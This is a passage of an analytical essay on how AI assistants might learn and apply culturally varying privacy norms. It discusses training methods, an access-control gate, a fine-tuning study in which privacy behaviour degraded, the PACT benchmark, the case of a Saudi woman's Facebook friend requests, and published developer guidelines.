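| Judge that reads annotations | 41 | 49 | 28 | 29 | 51 | 33 |

Lan and colleagues report that their method maintained task performance, but on this test it made all three models leave out more of what the task needed. The comparison may favor Tamber's method somewhat, because the judges that scored the test also read annotations. The best of the small models got only a third of the scenarios right, while GPT-5.5 got 63% right without any of this training.

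The trained reward model is the part of this work closest to a graded norm. For each pair of answers, its target was the average of the annotators' votes, on a scale from −2 to +2, and for each leak, its target was the share of annotators who had flagged it. But the model could answer only "yes" or "no" about a leak, so the answer that best matches people's views is "yes" whether 60% or 95% of them object. Opposite votes also cancel in the average, as they did in Jackson's intensity.

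The method also pools annotators from different countries, so a model trained on their votes learns nothing about how those countries differ.

### Training on the whole distribution

A developer who wants a model to learn both strength and agreement could train it on all the survey answers from one society instead of their average. The model gives each possible answer k a probability qₖ, and the survey gives the share of people pₖ who chose it. Training then reduces the loss

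L = −Σ pₖ ln qₖ

which is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the survey's shares.

In the divided society, where the answers are −4s and +4s, a model that gives 90% probability to 0 and 5% to each extreme has a loss of 3.0. A model that gives 10% to 0 and 45% to each extreme has a much lower loss, 0.8. Training on averages would score the two models equally, because both predict an average of exactly 0. In the indifferent society, the first model would have the lower loss.

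This method would teach degrees of acceptability better than any of the others. The model would learn the norms of the people surveyed, so a developer would need separate surveys for Qatar and Germany, and the model would still have to generalise to information flows the surveys didn't cover. The wording of the questions would also affect what the model learned. If a survey asked only what people would mind themselves, the model would learn their preferences instead of the norm.

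A model can learn what people think by matching the distribution of their opinions, but it needs a separate rule for deciding how to act. If 30% of a society would accept sending a photograph to a cousin, an assistant shouldn't send it three times out of ten.

### Rules outside the model

Some researchers think the model shouldn't make the decision at all. Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, put a gate between a language model and an organisation's documents. An accountable person or body, the "policy authority", writes the policy in advance. When somebody asks the model for a document, the gate checks:

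- the person's role, such as nurse, and the context in which they hold it;
- which roles may receive the document;
- how sensitive the document is;
- whom it concerns, and whether the person is assigned to that patient or employee.

If every check succeeds, the model gets the document. Otherwise it gets nothing, so it can't leak the contents. The checks don't depend on the wording of the request, so nobody could pass them by making a false claim about local customs.

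The researchers tested the gate on an invented clinic with 105 documents and 24 people, which makes 2,520 possible requests. It permitted 259 and denied 2,261, exactly as the policy required. This only confirms that the program works, since the gate is built to follow its policy.

Another experiment replaced the human who had labelled the documents with a language model. Seven configurations of six models put 78% to 86% of the documents in the right sensitivity category, but they reproduced the list of roles allowed to see a document only 23% to 80% of the time. With the models' labels, the gate released 9 to 64 documents that it should have withheld and refused 26 to 100 of the 259 legitimate requests. When a model labelled the same documents five times, 13 to 124 access decisions changed. Taking the majority of five labels hardly helped Claude Opus 4.8, and it gave Claude Sonnet 5 more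 wrongful releases than any of its single attempts.

Thornton and colleagues explain that a document's text shows what it contains but not who should receive it. The argument from unwritten norms seems stronger for a single clinic than it did for modesty, because no amount of reading would reveal whether this clinic lets its billing staff see diagnoses. Only one annotator wrote the correct labels, so some of the models' "errors" may be choices that another clinic would have made. The finding that the models contradicted themselves doesn't depend on those labels.

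The gate permits or denies access to a whole document, so it can't give a receptionist the time of an appointment and withhold the reason. It protects documents from people who aren't allowed to read them, but John's assistant is allowed to read his whole calendar, and the leak happens when it writes to his manager. A gate could help only if it treated the manager as the person making the request, and someone would then have to label John's lunches to show who may see them.

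### Whether a learned norm lasts

A privacy norm stored in a model's weights can disappear during later training unrelated to privacy, whereas a norm in a written policy stays until someone edits it.

For *Privacy Collapse*, published in January 2026, researchers wrote 3,000 requests to an office assistant, each with two equally useful responses. In one, the assistant asked for confirmation before using emails or files, while in the other it decided for itself what to use. Neither response violated anybody's privacy. The researchers then fine-tuned copies of six models on one set or the other.

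On PrivacyLens, the models that had learned to decide for themselves lost 70% of their accuracy on average, while those that had learned to ask first lost less than 1.5%. The worst models fell from about 90% correct to between 6% and 12%.

Fine-tuning on everyday data also reduced accuracy. Two GPT models lost 20% and 24% of their accuracy after training on empathetic conversations, 17% and 19% after customer support conversations, and 19% and 20% after computer code that prints its internal variables. School mathematics made almost no difference. After the training on empathetic and customer support conversations, the models' scores on a test of harmful requests changed by at most 2%, so a developer who ran only the usual safety tests would not have noticed the loss of accuracy.

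In the worst cases, the models seem to have learned to prefer sharing, so "collapse" may not be quite the right word. A model that had forgotten the norm and guessed between sharing and withholding would be right about half the time, far more often than 6%. In the one model the researchers examined internally, the direction that separates safe answers from leaky ones had nearly reversed by the last layer. Since the right answer in PrivacyLens is always to withhold, the test can't show whether the models could still distinguish one information flow from another.

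In one model, removing the 10% of training examples that pushed hardest against privacy reduced the loss caused by empathetic conversations from 24% to 15%. Putting up to 256 examples of the bolder assistant in the prompt, without any training, did no measurable harm. The experiments were mostly in English, and none tested whether models lose the norms of less documented societies first, which might happen if they learned those norms from fewer examples.

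### Learning the norm or asking the user

The models that learned to ask kept their norms, which raises the question of why an assistant should predict a norm when it could ask the user. She knows her own family better than any survey could describe it, and her answer can be as finely graded as she likes.

One reason to predict people's privacy choices instead of asking them is the number of questions they would have to answer. *PPM* (2016), a proposal for predicting privacy choices on social networks, argues that people can't weigh the benefits, the risks, the recipient and the context every time they share something, but that a computer might predict their choices. In the form-filling study, the final labels were "unsure" for about a quarter of the combinations of form and information. At that rate, a model that asked the user about each "unsure" item would ask nearly two questions for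 a form with seven fields.

The user may also be the wrong person to ask. A woman can tell her assistant how to treat a picture of herself, but not whether her friend minds having hers shared. If the assistant asks the friend, it reveals that the picture exists and that somebody wants it.

Asking for permission to share information can disclose it. A smart speaker that asks "Shall I mention the fertility clinic?" while a client is in the room has already mentioned it. If an assistant consults a model run by another company about whether it may share a diagnosis, that company now has the diagnosis. Ganesh and colleagues treat the prompt as something to protect, because the outside model and the connection to it may not be trustworthy. An assistant could ask such a model a more general question, such as whether one may tell a client about a colleague's medical appointment, and leave out the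 name and the illness. A refusal can also disclose private information. A gate that replies "you may not read this patient's psychotherapy notes" reveals that the patient is in therapy.

A delay can also reveal a secret. Suppose the brother in Doha asks every evening where his sister is, and on one evening in ten she is somewhere she would rather he didn't know about. The assistant checks with her before answering on all of those evenings and on 5% of the others. When the brother hears "I'll ask her", the chance that she has something to hide rises from 10% to about 69% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05)). If the assistant checked every evening, the delay would reveal nothing, but she would soon tire of being asked. She would do better to tell the assistant once, before he asks, what he may know.

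## Whether a model should follow the norm it predicts

The sister in Doha can tell her assistant what her brother may know, but her family may think this isn't hers to decide. An assistant that learned the family's norm perfectly would still have to choose between following it and following her instructions.

Abokhodair and Vieweg open their paper with a similar choice. Layla is 23 and works for a multinational consulting firm, one of the few Saudi workplaces at the time where women could attend meetings with men. She has used Facebook to keep in touch with female friends and relatives, but now male colleagues are sending her friend requests. She doesn't mind being friends with men on Facebook, and the contacts could help her career, but she knows that accepting the requests would disturb her family.

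### Predicting, respecting and enforcing

An assistant could do three different things with the family's norm:

- It predicts the norm if it tells Layla that her parents would probably be upset.
- It respects the norm if it adjusts its own conduct, for example by not reading the men's names aloud in the living room.
- It enforces the norm if it makes Layla comply, for example by deleting the requests before she sees them or by reporting them to her father.

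A guest can respect his host's norm by taking off his own shoes at the door, without enforcing it by making other guests take off theirs.

Software can enforce a norm without anyone quite intending it. Abokhodair and Vieweg recommend that the algorithms that suggest new friends should support suggestions of the same gender or of relatives, which they expect would spare women some uncomfortable incidents. If Layla could switch this on herself, it would help her respect the norm. If it were a fixed setting for everyone in Saudi Arabia, it would keep her colleagues off her screen whatever she wanted. (The researchers also want to make it easier to run several accounts, because some of their interviewees kept one for family and "judgmental" friends and another for "open minded" ones.)

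### Three positions

One position is that a model should follow local norms. Its defenders can point out that a product designed in California already reflects somebody's norms. Abokhodair and Vieweg complain that "a particular interpretation of privacy is foisted upon the users" of social media, and an assistant that applied American norms in Riyadh would do the same. Defenders can also point out that Layla's family, not the developer, has to live with the consequences of what she posts.

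A local norm may have less support than it seems to. A Saudi man told Abokhodair and Vieweg that privacy was not about his own beliefs but about "the audience and what they believe in". If an assistant also follows the norm, people like him have one more reason to comply. People also enforce norms inconsistently. An aunt who notices a friend request, for example, may decide to keep quiet. An assistant that reported every request would remove that discretion, and the people who most wanted the norm to change would have the least room to test it.

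Another position is that a model should follow its user, since the account and the career are Layla's. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, supports part of this view. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to "make their own choices and act within their own purview", even when doing so may harm their own interests.

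But Layla and her family disagree about what is hers to decide. If she accepts a colleague, he may be able to see her old pictures of friends without the headscarves they normally wear, and those friends haven't agreed to that. Her family would add that its reputation isn't hers alone to risk. "Follow the user" can't settle this without a rule about who may decide what, which is itself a privacy norm. The principle also protects Layla only while she is the user. If her father asks his own assistant to find out which men she has added, following the user means helping him watch her.

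The remaining position is that a model should follow a norm only if the norm serves legitimate ends. This is the standard in contextual integrity. Engelmann and Nissenbaum hold that privacy norms are legitimate "insofar as they support contextual ends, purposes, and values", and illegitimate insofar as they undermine these. A model using this standard could accept part of a norm and reject the rest.

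But someone has to judge those ends, and conscientious analysts may disagree. Diamantis cites Nora McDonald and Andrea Forte, who argue that an analysis based on norms can miss the concerns of vulnerable people. Diamantis himself worries about courts, where he expects such a flexible theory to favour corporations that can afford to argue case after case. In Layla's case, a model trained by a foreign company would make the judgement, and her parents could reasonably question its right to do so.

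### Assessing Layla's case

The theory's descriptive stage starts with the information flow. If Layla accepts the male colleague's request, she is the sender and the main subject, he is the recipient, and the information is whatever her account shows him. She consents to sharing it and gets to see his account in return. Her friends are subjects too if they appear in her pictures.

The next step is to find the established norm, and this case has two. Her family expects her not to mix online with men who are not mahram. Her firm puts men and women in the same meetings, so contact between colleagues is presumably ordinary there. Facebook brings the two contexts together on one page, so the flow departs from the family's norm but not from the firm's.

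The ethical stage has to settle questions that the descriptive stage can't. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu divide it into three levels, the first of which is about who gains and who loses. Layla would gain contacts that her male colleagues can make without hesitation. But she would risk a quarrel at home, which is serious in a society where, as Abokhodair and Vieweg explain, keeping up ties with relatives is a religious duty. Her family could lose standing if others found out, and her friends would be harmed if men saw them without their headscarves.

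At the second level, the analyst considers values such as justice and fairness. If Layla had a brother at the same firm, he could probably accept requests from the same colleagues without anyone objecting, which counts against the norm. Her autonomy also counts against it, since she doesn't mind the requests. If she avoided men online out of piety, her autonomy would count in the norm's favour. Her parents can reply that they also have a right to live by their religion, but that right supports their own conduct better than it supports controlling their adult daughter's conduct.

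The third level concerns the purposes of the context. A workplace exists to get work done, which is harder if some staff can't reach others. But colleagues don't need Layla's holiday pictures to work on a consulting project. A family exists partly to look after its members, and a good reputation may help Layla's sisters to marry. But supervision can also defeat that purpose, because the father whose daughter blocked him on Facebook would be unlikely to hear if she got into trouble there.

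One part of the norm, keeping uncovered pictures of Layla's friends from male colleagues, does well at every level of the assessment. The other part, forbidding Layla all online contact with those colleagues, does badly on fairness and on the purpose of work. The main argument for it is the harm to reputation, which exists only because other families hold the same norm. An assistant acting for Layla should therefore warn her what a new contact would be able to see, offer to put colleagues on a restricted list that can't see the old photographs, and then do as she decides.

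An analyst who cared more about family honour could reject this conclusion, and the theory could not prove that analyst wrong. A restricted list or a work messaging service would narrow the disagreement, because either would show the men hardly more of Layla than they see in a meeting. The two positions would still differ widely only if her family objected to the contact itself.

They also differ according to whom the assistant serves:

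| Assistant acts for | Follow local norms | Follow the user | Follow legitimate norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layla | Declines the requests | Accepts them if she wishes | Warns her, offers a restricted list, then does as she decides |
| Her father | Reports what it can find | Reports what it can find | Explains the norm but doesn't search her account |
| Her employer | Keeps men and women apart | Presses her to accept if the firm wants it | Offers a work channel and keeps her reasons private |

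The father's assistant may help him raise the subject with his daughter. It shouldn't look through her contacts without her knowledge, because she is an adult and the search would damage the trust the family depends on. The search would be acceptable if she were twelve and a stranger had written to her.

The employer's assistant could wrongly treat Layla's refusal as a lack of team spirit, or reveal private information about her by telling the men that her family disapproves. It could also leave her out of a mixed team chat because it predicts that her family would object. That would enforce a norm she has not invoked, and she could miss a promotion as a result.

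### When models have to choose

*Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tests whether models favor a custom or a personal preference when the two conflict. Its benchmark, PACT, starts from 6,640 scenarios drawn from NORMAD's stories about etiquette and from CultureAtlas, a collection based on Wikipedia. GPT-4o wrote a plausible preference to set against each custom, and the model must either follow the custom or allow the preference. In one scenario, an American woman staying with a family in Afghanistan is about to go out with them. She can cover her hair with a hijab, as is expected, or leave it uncovered and wear a loose scarf around her neck.

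Each scenario has an actor, who must do something, and a receiver, whose country sets the custom. The researchers varied the age and gender of both, and whether the actor came from the receiver's country, a nearby one or a distant one. That makes 48 versions of each scenario and 318,720 versions in all. They also varied whether the actor, the receiver or both wanted to depart from the custom.

The table shows how often six models allowed the preference, as a percentage of their valid answers.

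| Scenarios from | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen 3 4B | OLMo 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CultureAtlas | 34 | 28 | 24 | 13 | 3 | 1 |
| NORMAD | 45 | 28 | 2 | 8 | 21 | 1 |

The models' ranking is stable only at the extremes, with Llama and GPT-5.4 mini allowing the preference most often and Mistral hardly ever. DeepSeek and OLMo swap places depending on the source. The exact figures are even less reliable than the ranking. GPT-5.4 mini's two scores are identical to the second decimal, but another table in the paper lists it at about 36%, and Llama allowed the preference more than 74% of the time in a separate experiment. Telling the models to balance culture and preference changed most of their scores by only about one percentage point.

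Borah and colleagues also tested larger versions of the five open models. These allowed a departure from custom in 1.9% of cases when only the actor wanted it, 8.7% when only the receiver did, and 26.2% when both did. So the models usually chose the custom even when neither person wanted to follow it. Layla's situation is similar, because she and her colleague both want to connect and the relatives who object are elsewhere. PACT has no role for absent relatives, so it can't show whether a model would defer to them for a good reason or simply choose the custom.

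The researchers then put 63 of the scenarios to 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants answered what they would do themselves and what most people would consider appropriate. These are the percentages of answers that favoured the preference:

| | Would do it themselves | Think it appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 42 | 30 |
| South Africa | 34 | 41 |
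| India | 24 | 19 |
| United Kingdom | 24 | 22 |
| United States | 23 | 27 |

Brazilians allowed themselves more freedom than they thought proper, and South Africans allowed themselves less. So a model that correctly predicted the norm in either country would still be wrong about what many people there want to do.

Participants agreed with each other least when they judged scenarios set in their own country. Borah and colleagues suggest that people notice more variety in their own group and rely on simpler ideas about others. If they are right, a foreign norm can look firm mainly because the observer is far away. That is a reason for caution about a model's picture of Saudi Arabia, where PACT's models were among the least willing to allow preferences. (The scenarios differ between countries, so some of that may come from which Saudi customs the benchmark includes.)

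The models didn't reproduce these disagreements. Qwen often picked the option that most people chose for themselves, but it allowed the preference in only 11% of its own answers to that question. The researchers also had each model answer every scenario as 20 different people, to test whether its answers varied most where human opinion was most divided. The highest correlation was 0.24, for GPT-5.4 mini.

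This correlation measures whether a model's answers vary more where people disagree more, not whether the model knows where people disagree. A model might give the same answer 20 times and still estimate correctly, if asked, that 40% of people would object. But the result matters for an assistant that asks its user only when it is unsure, because it would often ask about settled customs and fail to ask about contested ones. Most of the tested models are small, and the scenarios concern manners more than information flows, so a larger model might do better with Layla's requests.

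### When two societies' norms meet

Layla's firm is multinational, so some of the men who write to her may come from places where a friend request means little. When the sender's and recipient's societies have different norms for a message, an assistant could follow the sender's norm, the recipient's norm or whichever is stricter.

Following the stricter norm works well for most photographs, because nobody can take back a disclosure. It fails when one side needs the information. When the London pharmacy asked a Saudi customer for photo ID, she would have gone home without her medicine if she had followed the stricter norm.

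A better starting point is the norm of the person the information concerns, since that person usually bears the consequences. Suppose an American bank asks a Saudi customer for his mother's name as a security question. The bank considers this routine, but he may be ashamed for other men to know her name. His assistant should ask him before copying the name from his contacts, and should look for another security question. The example also complicates the rule, because the name is his mother's and she may not mind other men knowing it.

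The models in PACT seem to apply the norm of the receiver's country but partly excuse foreigners from it. They allowed the preference in about 12% of cases when both people came from the same country, and in up to 17% when the actor came from elsewhere. People, by contrast, were more willing to follow their own preferences at home and deferred more to custom when they imagined themselves in a distant country. No Saudis took part, but if they resemble the people who did, a model would be strictest with Layla at home, where she would be most willing to follow her own preferences.

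An assistant may also be wrong about which society its user belongs to. PACT states everyone's country, while a real assistant may know only a user's name or language. Someone named Layla could live in Morocco, Iran or Chicago, and Algerians and Saudis answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently. In PACT, country shifted models' choices by 7.8%, compared with 1% for age and 0.7% for gender, so guessing someone's country wrong could matter much more than guessing their age wrong.

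A correct guess may not help much either. When Borah and colleagues told the models the country, age and gender of the people whose answers they should match, Qwen's and OLMo's answers moved closer to those people's answers, but DeepSeek's moved further away.

These mistakes are also hard to notice. Suppose 1,000 women with Arabic names use an assistant, and 300 of them want it to turn away requests from men. If it does this for all 1,000, it goes against the wishes of 700 women, and most will never find out because they never see the requests. If it instead shows each woman the first request and asks what to do with others like it, each has to answer one short question.

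### Developers' published rules

Anthropic recommends a similar exercise to Claude, which is to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. If the message is "Which men has my daughter added on Facebook?", some senders will have a young child whom a stranger has contacted, and others will have a 23-year-old daughter. Claude could ask how old the daughter is and give general advice, but a policy of searching the account would expose every adult daughter among the 1,000.

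How Claude should treat Layla and her father depends largely on which of them is a principal, Anthropic's term for someone whose instructions Claude acts on. The principals are Anthropic, operators (the businesses and individuals that build products with Claude) and users. If Layla is the user, her father is not a principal. Claude doesn't represent him, but it should still "exercise good judgment regarding the interests and wellbeing of any non ...". If he is the user, Layla is the non-principal and has to rely on that clause and on the general rules against harming third parties.

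If Layla's employer provides the assistant, the employer is the operator. It may limit what Claude does for her but may not turn Claude against her basic interests. By default, Claude must also refuse to facilitate "clearly illegal actions against users, including unauthorized data collection or privacy violations". Pressing her to accept her colleagues' requests would probably be legal, so that rule wouldn't prevent it.

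For harder cases, Anthropic lists values that Claude should weigh, in no particular order. They include "Individual privacy and freedom from undue surveillance" and "People’s autonomy and right to self-determination". The list has no entry for local custom, religion or family. It also treats privacy as belonging to individuals, although the Gulf interviewees often meant their families' privacy. And it doesn't specify whose standard determines whether a father's supervision is "undue".

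Anthropic's honesty rules for Claude are stricter than the ones many people follow. Claude should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone it’s interacting with", and this includes white lies. If Layla had male friends on Facebook and her father asked about them, a loyal cousin might well tell him that she had none. Her assistant could decline to answer but couldn't tell him that.

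The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* includes this commitment: "We are committed to safeguarding individuals’ privacy in their interactions with AI." That covers Layla's own conversations with ChatGPT, but it doesn't mention people whom a user talks about, such as the friends in her photographs. OpenAI also promises to tell people when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, such as changes "due to local laws". That promise doesn't include a rule for when a model should adapt to a local custom that no law requires.

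In a post about an earlier version, OpenAI wrote that a model should never give detailed instructions for "violating personal privacy", but should answer culturally sensitive questions thoughtfully and "without promoting any particular agenda". A model that followed this advice could explain to Layla what her family would probably think. The advice is less useful if she asks the model to handle the requests for her, because accepting, declining or not answering them would each favour somebody.
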